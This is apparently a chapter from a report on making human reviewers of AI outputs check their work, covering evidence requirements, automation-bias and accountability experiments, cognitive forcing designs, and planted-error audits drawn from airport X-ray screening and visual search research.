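Requiring evidence for clearances benefits the organisation if

*p* · Δ*q* · *H* > Δ*c* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · *K*

Here Δ*q* is the increase in the share of faults that reviewers catch, and *H* is the harm done by each fault they miss, so the left side is the average harm that the requirement prevents per output. On the right, Δ*c* is the added cost of review, *r* is the additional share of sound outputs that reviewers flag, and *K* is the cost of each false flag. Reviewers' own payoffs matter only through their effect on how they review.

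Suppose the requirement raises detection by 30 percentage points (Δ*q* = 0.3) and a missed fault does 5,000 units of harm. The extra work loses 10 units per output, and reviewers wrongly flag another 5% of sound outputs, which loses 200 units each time.

| Error rate (*p*) | Harm prevented per output | Added cost per output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 15 | 19.9 | −4.9 |

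The requirement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks at an error rate of 2% but not at 1%, and the two are equal at about 1.3%. False flags account for half of the drawbacks. Without them, the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks at 1% too.

Δ*q* is the hardest value to estimate, because organisations rarely know how many faults their reviewers miss. If most of the justifications are empty, Δ*q* will be small but much of the cost will remain. At a 2% error rate, the requirement has to raise detection by about 20 percentage points to break even.

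An average error rate can also hide large differences between outputs. Suppose a queue with an average error rate of 1% contains 900 routine outputs with a rate of 0.4% and 100 risky ones with a rate of 6.4%. Requiring evidence for all 1,000 would lose about 4,900 units, while requiring it only for the risky ones would gain about 7,700. To do the latter, the organisation would need to identify the risky outputs before anyone reviews them.

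### Sending the uncertain cases to people

One possible guide is the AI's own confidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, about 1,500 participants each judged 30 statements while being shown an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

When the AI was completely unsure, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure.

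The researchers then tested a policy that let the AI decide the confident cases and sent the rest to a new group of people. This policy got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help and about 73.3% for the AI alone. Human time per statement, averaged over all cases, fell from about 45 seconds to 20. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people couldn't see the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the AI's estimate.

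"Confident" overstates the AI's certainty in some of the automated cases. When the AI gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the policy accepts it as true without review, although three in ten such statements are false. This makes sense if the aim is to get the most answers right and the available reviewers would do worse. It would be a poor policy for the payment code, where a missed fault does far more harm than a false flag. An organisation where one kind of error does more harm than the other would need a different cut-off, and it would have to keep checking that the AI's stated probabilities match its real error rates.

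The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI.

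## How people respond when told to verify or explain their verdicts

The simplest way to get reviewers to examine outputs is to tell them to. In the inspection model, an instruction without consequences has no effect because it doesn't change the reviewer's payoffs. But people don't always act on payoffs alone, and psychologists have tested several such instructions, many of them in flight simulators.

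### Telling people to check

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five experiments with university students. In the first, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

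Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and following one of these is a false clearance. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or about 65%, although the gauges or map showed that each was wrong. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

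The students with the aid were still more accurate on average, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the students without it.

On average, the students underestimated how many of the aid's instructions were correct, putting the figure at 82% when it was 94%. But those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of the wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

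Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students. Some students flew alone and others in pairs. Half of the crews had the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and each crew received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check it, and taught about the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

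Only the training about errors had a statistically clear effect. The drop from 3.84 to 3.31 could be due to chance, but with about 32 crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The "Verify" prompt made no detectable difference, and nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

Training about errors may have worked because it described a specific mistake and how to avoid it, while "you must verify" only states a duty. Students who received the training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

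Adding a second person did not help either. The students in each pair watched the same screen, but only one of them pressed the buttons, and the other also had multiplication problems to do. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. That suggestion is at odds with the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, although those two people, unlike the students, must work separately.

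These students all took part for course credit and lost nothing by following a wrong instruction, so the inspection model would also predict that few of them would check. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a notice on a screen, but not of an instruction backed by audits and penalties.

### Not looking, not seeing and not objecting

A fault can get past a reviewer who doesn't look for it, looks but doesn't recognise it, or recognises it and lets it pass. Demanding evidence mainly addresses the failure to look.

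Suppose a reviewer inspects half of the outputs, spots 80% of the faults in those (*q* = 0.8, as before), and reports 90% of the faults they spot. The catch rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Faults caught per 100 |
|---|---|
| As described | 36 |
| Inspects every output | 72 |
| Inspects half, but reports every fault they spot | 40 |
| Inspects every output, but spots only 30% of the faults | 27 |

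If reviewers can't recognise most of the faults, requiring them to inspect everything still lets nearly three-quarters of the faults through. The reviewers then write sincere justifications for clearing the faulty outputs, which an auditor would have no reason to penalise.

Skitka ran the other three experiments to find out why people follow wrong instructions. In one, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Skitka asked the students 18 times which engine they would shut down, varying the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

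Students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear power station also found no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing what they saw.

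This is reasonable evidence, but the choices were hypothetical and the students had plenty of time. A busy pilot who glances at a gauge that contradicts the computer might still assume the gauge is wrong.

In the car and power station experiments, students also leaned towards stopping the car or shutting down the reactor when either source recommended it and the other reported no problem. This preference for action may have contributed to the mistakes in the simulator, where following an instruction meant pressing a button. In a review queue with default approval, reviewers usually clear an output by leaving it alone, so the same preference would encourage them to object.

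Failing to recognise faults is a separate problem. Telling the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment to look harder would not have taught them the accounting rules they needed to spot the subtler errors.

Reviewers can also notice a fault and approve the output anyway because they expect trouble if they object. Requiring them to explain their approvals could make this harder, since they would have to leave the fault out of a signed account. But it could also lead them to write a more persuasive case for approval, as people often do when they have to justify themselves.

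### When having to justify a decision improves it

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean people's expectation that they may have to justify their views or actions to someone else. Cummings reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested it by requiring people in a flight simulator to justify their strategies and results. These participants missed fewer unannounced events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall.

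In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more carefully, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable.

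The two results may be compatible. Professional pilots already answer to airlines, regulators and passengers, so an experimenter can add little accountability, while volunteers in a laboratory start with almost none. It is also unclear whether feeling accountable made pilots check, or whether careful pilots are more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

In 1999, Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability. Tetlock later told an interviewer, Beck (2017), that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone, respect that person, don't know that person's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

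In an experiment reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

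The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity. People who saw only one side of capital punishment scored low, and people who weighed several considerations and connected them scored high. The results supported three predictions.

| Situation | Typical response |
|---|---|
| The audience's views are known | Move towards those views |
| The audience's views are unknown and the person has not yet taken a position | Consider possible objections in advance |
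| The person has already taken a position | Think of reasons why it is right |

Questions of political opinion don't have correct answers, so the experiment cannot show that more complex thinking was more accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify themselves relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident in their predictions.

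On many review forms, the reviewer clicks "approve" and then fills in a box headed "reason", by which time they have a position to defend. An organisation could reverse the order, so that the reviewer records what they checked and found before the verdict buttons become available. The reviewer should also know from the start that someone may question the record.

Keeping the audience's views unknown is harder, because most reviewers know what their managers want, as Cigna's doctors did from their monthly scorecards. If reviewers believe their manager wants quick approvals, having to answer to that manager may encourage them to approve. An auditor with no stake in how quickly outputs are reviewed would be a better audience.

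Professionals respond to such expectations too. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

### Judging the checking or the result

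A two-sided rule makes reviewers accountable for their process (what they examined and how), while the penalty for missed faults makes them accountable for the outcome. Researchers have often recommended process accountability because people judged only on results may become anxious or stick with earlier mistakes.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people made judgements from several clues and were held accountable either for how they reached their judgements or for how accurate those judgements were. Process accountability led to better judgements when the task was simple and people could work through the clues analytically, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Asking reviewers how they reached a verdict may therefore help when they are checking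 whether a figure matches its source, but may not when they are judging whether a patient's symptoms fit together.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that, in a large forecasting tournament, forecasters judged on accuracy outperformed those judged on their reasoning, and that the gap grew over time. But forecasters judged on their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and their explanations made the people who read them more accurate. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

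Reviewers are likely to learn less than forecasters from being held accountable for outcomes. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but reviewers may never do so, especially when the chance of discovery, *d*, is low. An organisation that introduces a two-sided rule should still keep some penalty or reward tied to actual mistakes, because reviewers may otherwise concentrate on writing good explanations.

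### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to change when reviewers see the AI's answer. Designers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested answers and correctly identified the ingredient 75% of the time.

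In one forcing design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
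|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Participant followed the AI | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Participant chose another wrong ingredient | 51% | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The share of participants who followed the AI fell by less, 0.36 standard deviations. Participants did even better with no AI.

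The table also distinguishes mistakes that came from relying on the AI from those that came from limited ability. About half of the participants' unaided answers were wrong, so no forcing design could be expected to eliminate mistakes. In a quarter of the answers in the forcing designs, participants rejected the AI's faulty suggestion but gave another wrong answer. They would have been right to flag the output, but could not have corrected it.

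Averaged over all the meals, however, participants were no more accurate with the forcing designs. They identified the right ingredient 57% of the time, against 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. These averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, this loss cancelled out the gain on the other meals. If the same differences held at an AI error rate of 5%, forcing would reduce overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%, although it might still be worthwhile if false clearances did much more harm than false flags.

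Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation in which participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. The difference in average liking between the two types of design (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale) could be due to chance, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

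Forcing designs may also favour people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these participants got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. Other participants got it right 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing helped both groups about equally when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

In the inspection model, a compulsory wait removes much of the time a reviewer saves by not looking. If an inspection takes 30 seconds and the approval button stays locked for 30 seconds, inspecting the output takes no longer than approving it without looking. With such a lock, a Cigna doctor could not have signed a denial in 1.2 seconds. But the doctor could have answered emails during the wait, and reading the file would still have taken effort.

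### Making faults easier to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people rely on AI partly because checking it takes too much effort. They tested this by asking participants to pick the correct exit from a maze out of four options, with help from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. The mazes came in three sizes, the largest 50 squares by 50.

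Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. Seeing the route reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted in the largest mazes. It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, presumably because people could check the answer fairly easily without it.

Other participants received the route as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than those with a highlighted route, and about as many as those with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but following it through the maze was tedious. In a small further test, the researchers coloured the route blue after the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

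In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned one cent. This may have worked better than the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which went only to the top tenth of workers, because it rewarded every correct answer.

These results match the inspection model closely. Highlighting the route lowers *c*, the effort of looking, and a larger payment raises what the participant loses by accepting a wrong answer. The blue route also made the fault almost impossible to overlook, which raises *q*. But the researchers knew where each fault was and designed the explanations to expose it. A real system that could detect that its route crossed a wall would not normally recommend that route.

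### Explanations that make people agree

AI-written explanations can have the opposite effect when the reviewer has nothing definite to check them against. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for improving health equity. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale for each.

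The 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions. Those with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Written rationales further increased their reliance on the AI, and persuasive rationales that were consistent across the judging criteria increased it most. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the rationales made evaluators more inclined to defer to the AI even when it was wrong, and the AI's advice led them to pass up promising ideas.

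Both groups with AI help outperformed the people working alone, and more agreement is not necessarily worse. The danger is that a rationale increases agreement whether or not the recommendation is sound. In the maze, anyone could see that a route crossed a wall, but a screener reading that a health project "lacks a clear path to scale" has no similarly visible error to check for and may judge the explanation by how well it reads.

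A recommendation can also be right when some of the reasons given for it are wrong. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovators, uses AI to help screen entries. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that in 53% of cases where the AI and human reviewers both rejected an entry, the reviewers thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong. They still considered 63% of its overall written rationales clear and accurate enough to use.

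When a rule requires reviewers to justify agreeing with the AI, and the AI's rationale is on the screen, they can copy it into the form with almost no effort. The result may look better than an honest note. At MIT Solve's rate, more than half of the copied justifications for rejecting an entry would contain a reason that a careful reviewer disputes, even though that reviewer reached the same verdict. An organisation could hide the rationale until the reviewer has recorded their own observations. It should not ask for a provisional verdict at that stage, because a reviewer who has already taken a position may defend it against good advice.

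### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the full two-sided rule by comparing reviewers who must support either verdict with evidence to reviewers who need not. Existing studies each test part of it. Beck and colleagues required extra work only for rejections. The accountability experiments made people expect to justify themselves, but did not require them to produce evidence before clearing each output. The forcing designs made people think or wait, but not give reasons.

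A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to the four possible rules, which range from requiring reasons for neither verdict to requiring them for both. It would also check the justifications in only some groups, since the model predicts that unchecked justifications achieve little. To distinguish the causes of missed faults, the researchers could record whether reviewers opened the relevant evidence, then show it to them directly and ask them to judge it. Reviewers who still could not recognise the fault would need training or a better tool rather than a stricter form.

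Such an experiment would have to be large if its error rate were realistic. Suppose the rule raises the share of faults caught from 36% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 190 faulty outputs in each group. Each group would have to review about 380 outputs if half were faulty, but about 9,600 if only 2% were, and even more if some reviewers were consistently better than others.

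## Checking reviewers with planted errors and audits

Requiring reviewers to justify clearances changes little unless someone can detect justifications written without checking the output. In the worked example, auditors have to catch about 3.7% of these justifications for the requirement to have much effect.

An organisation can re-review a random sample of clearances, plant known errors among the outputs, or try to reproduce the evidence a reviewer gave.

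### What each check can detect

In a random re-review, a second person inspects a random sample of the cleared outputs from scratch. Suppose this person also finds 80% of faults. If the first reviewer never looked, re-reviewing 100 clearances has an 80% chance of finding at least one fault. The chance is still 28% if the first reviewer inspected everything, so one missed fault is weak evidence that the first reviewer didn't look.

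Re-reviewing a random sample is better than planting errors for measuring how many faults get through, because the sample can include kinds of fault that nobody thought to test for. But it undercounts them if both reviewers miss the same faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research in which two people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets. The second reviewer also has little reason to look hard, since even fewer faults remain after the first review.

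A planted error reveals more about a reviewer than an audited item does. A reviewer who never looks misses every planted error, while one who inspects every item misses 20% of them and so would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. Anthropic used this method when it tested whether people noticed a dangerous command in Claude Code.

An auditor reproduces a reviewer's evidence by rerunning the test the reviewer named or opening the document they cited. This can expose an empty justification even when the output is sound. If auditors check 5% of justifications and recognise 80% of the empty ones they check, they catch 4% of all empty justifications, which is just enough in the worked example.

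If the payment code is sound, a reviewer's claim that it passed the test for double charging will hold up in the audit even if the reviewer never ran the test. A reviewer who must also record the payment number from each simulated request would have to run the test or invent numbers that might not match the log.

### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one on a share *ρ* of tasks, chosen at random. The employer already knows the right answer to these tasks and pays a bonus, *b*, for each one that the reviewer corrects. Reviewers know *ρ* and *b* but not which tasks contain planted errors.

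Let *e* be the reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of catching a fault, *q*(*e*), and the burden of the effort, *c*(*e*), both rise with *e*. If *μ*(*b*) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, the expected gain from the scheme is

*ρ* · *q*(*e*) · *μ*(*b*) − *c*(*e*)

A little more effort raises the first term at the rate *ρ* · *q*′(*e*) · *μ*(*b*) and the burden at the rate *c*′(*e*). The reviewer does best where the two rates are equal:

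*ρ* · *μ*(*b*) · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

This is the condition in their Theorem 4.1. The AI's error rate, *p*, does not appear in it, so a better AI does not weaken the incentive. In the simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so the condition becomes *e* = *ρ* · *μ*(*b*), which means that effort equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the value of the bonus.

Suppose 5% of tasks contain planted faults, the bonus is 16, and the reviewer is risk-neutral. Effort is then 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so the reviewer catches 80% of faults, planted or real. The employer pays an average of 0.64 per task in bonuses (0.05 × 16 × 0.8). Halving the share of tasks with planted faults and doubling the bonus would produce the same effort at the same average pay. For a risk-averse reviewer, the bonus would have to more than double, because they value a rare large bonus less than a frequent small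 one with the same average.

The simplest case assumes that the first bit of effort is almost free. In the inspection model, by contrast, the reviewer either looks, at a burden of 5, or does not look at all. A small bonus would then have no effect. Inspection becomes worthwhile when

*ρ* · *q* · (*b* − *f*) + (1 − *ρ*) · *p* · *q* · (*dL* − *f*) > *c*

With the usual values (an error rate of 2% and a bonus of 100), the employer has to plant errors in at least 5.9% of tasks to get the reviewer to inspect. That raises the total share of faulty items to about 7.8%, the threshold at which the reviewer would have inspected anyway. With a bonus of 500, planting errors in 1% of tasks would be enough.

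### Why ordinary spot checks are different

Many employers already test reviewers on "gold questions", tasks with known answers. If the AI's suggestions on these tasks are right 98% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every suggestion scores 98%. Random spot checks have the same weakness, and they are among the accuracy-based pay schemes that the impossibility theorems cover. When an error is planted, the AI's suggestion is certain to be wrong, so a reviewer who accepts every suggestion will get that task wrong.

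In the simplest case, a reviewer who earns *R* for each correct answer exerts effort *p* · *R*. Effort therefore stays at 0.8 only if *R* is 0.8/*p*.

| AI error rate (*p*) | Average pay per task, if pay depends on accuracy | Average bonus per task, with 5% planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 39.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 799.8 | 0.64 |

Checking only one answer in ten would save the employer work, but it would not reduce this pay. The reviewer would need ten times as much for each correct answer that the employer checked, so the average pay would stay the same.

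### Results from simulated reviewers

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in computer simulations. One used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate public approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. An AI predicted people's answers from details such as age and gender, and simulated annotators corrected some of the predictions.

The researchers compared the planted-error scheme with three alternatives. The first used only annotators' labels, the second combined AI predictions with labels for a random sample, and the third sent annotators more of the cases where the AI was unsure. In all three, pay was high enough to produce an effort of 0.8, and the researchers corrected the estimates for the errors that remained. The planted-error scheme, which also sent annotators more of the uncertain cases, cost about 80% less for the same precision. In a second simulation,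 using data on protein structure, it saved about 70%.

The simulated annotators followed the scheme's own formulas, so these savings show what the theory implies, not how people behave. In a further test, the annotators made only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. All the simulations measured the precision of a statistical estimate, which can allow for missed errors on average, but a review queue has to stop individual faults.

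### Reviewers who flag everything

Yin and colleagues' reviewers earn the bonus only if they give the right answer. But if a review form has just two buttons, "clear" and "flag", a reviewer could collect every bonus by flagging everything.

The economist David Rahman (2010), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a way to give a monitor a reason to check. A restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. She sometimes secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

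Rahman's formal version sets the payments so that a reviewer who doesn't check earns the same on average by flagging or clearing. If 5% of items are planted, the reviewer earns 20 for flagging a planted item and about 1.05 for clearing any other item. Always flagging and always clearing both earn an average of 1 per item, while a reviewer who checks and is always right earns 2. The rarer the planted items, the larger the payment for catching one has to be. The scheme fails if whoever plants the errors tells the reviewer where they are.

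If an organisation applied this rule directly to a review queue, it would punish reviewers for honest reports. If a waiter stole from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would lose his wage for reporting the theft. The organisation would therefore have to investigate flags on unplanted outputs and pay reviewers for the correct ones.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors for years to check the screeners who look at X-rays of luggage. Their problem is similar to that of people who review automated outputs, because almost every bag is harmless. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells screeners how they did. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules,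 screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the inserted false threats, but it is unclear how well such scores predict the detection of real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that a high score on inserted images guarantees good screening.

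Some of the images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, deliberately including extra images of threats that screeners had missed. After adjusting for this, they found that 34% of images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for odd images instead of weapons.

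*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data on the system are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

Pass marks can also be unfair if there are too few planted errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors on average, sees 50 planted ones a month, and must catch at least 75% of those to pass. This reviewer would fail almost one month in five through bad luck alone.

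### How often people miss what seldom appears

Planted errors might help even without a bonus, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools among other objects. A later experiment used realistic X-rays of baggage.

Researchers have found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists read the same mammograms in their normal work and in a set where cancer was common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from a game in which players screen luggage.

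| Task | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 30% (in 1% of images) | 7% (in 50%) |
| Realistic baggage X-rays | 46% (in 2% of images) | 20% (in 50%) |
| Mammograms | 30% (normal clinical work) | 12% (cancer common) |
| Luggage-screening game | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) |

The mammogram study is better evidence that rarity itself matters, because it compares the same cancers, whereas the game compares different items, some of which may be harder to see.

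*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. In legal terms, they raised their standard of proof. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller.

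Reluctance may not be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every item whether they were right made them even more reluctant, probably because the feedback kept showing them how rare the targets were. An organisation that wants reviewers to expect faults should therefore be careful about giving feedback on every output. Feedback on planted errors alone makes faults seem more common.

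### More detections or just more flags

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave screeners five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners found threats more reliably in that set, and the improvement carried over to the last set, where threats were rare again. According to Chen and Howe, such effects fade within a few dozen items. This is a reason to spread planted errors throughout the work.

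Becker and colleagues tested planted targets in four experiments with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. In one of them, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary images raised detection in the ordinary images from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When the researchers planted only one of these letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but did not examine more shapes overall, which may explain the result.

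Chen and Howe obtained a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. To keep the workload equal, only one person first examined each ordinary image in the planted-target condition, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew that targets had been planted.

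In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants searched for a T and found more of them when targets were planted, but there was only weak evidence that they got better at distinguishing targets from everything else. In the second, they had to tell fuzzy discs, which stood for malignant tumours, from sharp-edged ones. Detection probably rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and discrimination did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and none were radiologists, so the results are limited evidence about trained staff.

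The two sets of results may differ because of how clear the targets were. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so planted targets can help by directing attention. With a fuzzy disc, people who expect more targets may accept weaker evidence. If so, planted errors would be more useful for finding a wrong digit than for judging whether a medical recommendation is reasonable.

False flags matter more when real faults are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a rise in the false-flag rate from 7% to 20% would add about 130 false flags per 1,000 outputs, which contain only 20 real faults. Planting errors in a very large share of outputs would increase false flags further. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) reports more false alarms in a simulated baggage search when 98% of bags contained a target.

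### Plants that reviewers recognise

A bonus for catching planted errors affects a reviewer's effort on an ordinary task only if the reviewer thinks the task might contain one. In the simplest case, that effort equals the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the task contains a planted error, multiplied by the value of the bonus. If reviewers can recognise every planted error at a glance, the bonus gives them no reason to inspect anything else.

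Planted errors also become less effective when reviewers can recognise some of them. Suppose 5% of tasks are planted, the bonus is 16, and reviewers immediately recognise 34% of the plants, which is the share of airport images that screeners rated as flawed or implausible. A task that looks normal then has only about a 3.4% chance of being planted, so effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.54. Reviewers would catch 54% of real faults but 69% of plants, because they would always catch the obvious ones, and the organisation would overestimate how good its reviewers were.

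Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes by the AI that someone later corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited. They also include only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already caught, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that plants may not help reviewers find other kinds. An organisation can create as many plants as it wants by altering correct outputs, but they may be too obvious or too unlike real faults.

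*Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* describes a test of automated reviewers that uses planted errors, and acknowledges that these may not match naturally occurring errors in scientific papers. The test also includes a clean copy of each paper, so the researchers can count false flags as well as missed errors. Tests of human reviewers need error-free outputs for the same reason.

### Plants that escape, and clearances that remain untested

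A missed threat image is harmless because the weapon exists only on the screen, but a missed bug planted in an online shop's payment code could charge real customers twice. Suppose an organisation adds 50 planted errors to 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are already faulty. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss four real ones and ten planted ones. If nobody removes the planted errors afterwards, the organisation will release 14 faults instead of four. It should plant bugs only in a copy of the code that its release system cannot publish, and keep a separate list of them in case the person who planted them leaves.

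A reviewer who catches most planted errors may still write an empty justification for a particular output. Planted errors measure how often a reviewer notices faults across many outputs, so they cannot show whether the reviewer examined a particular payment change or copied the justification from a similar one. An auditor still has to check the evidence for that change.

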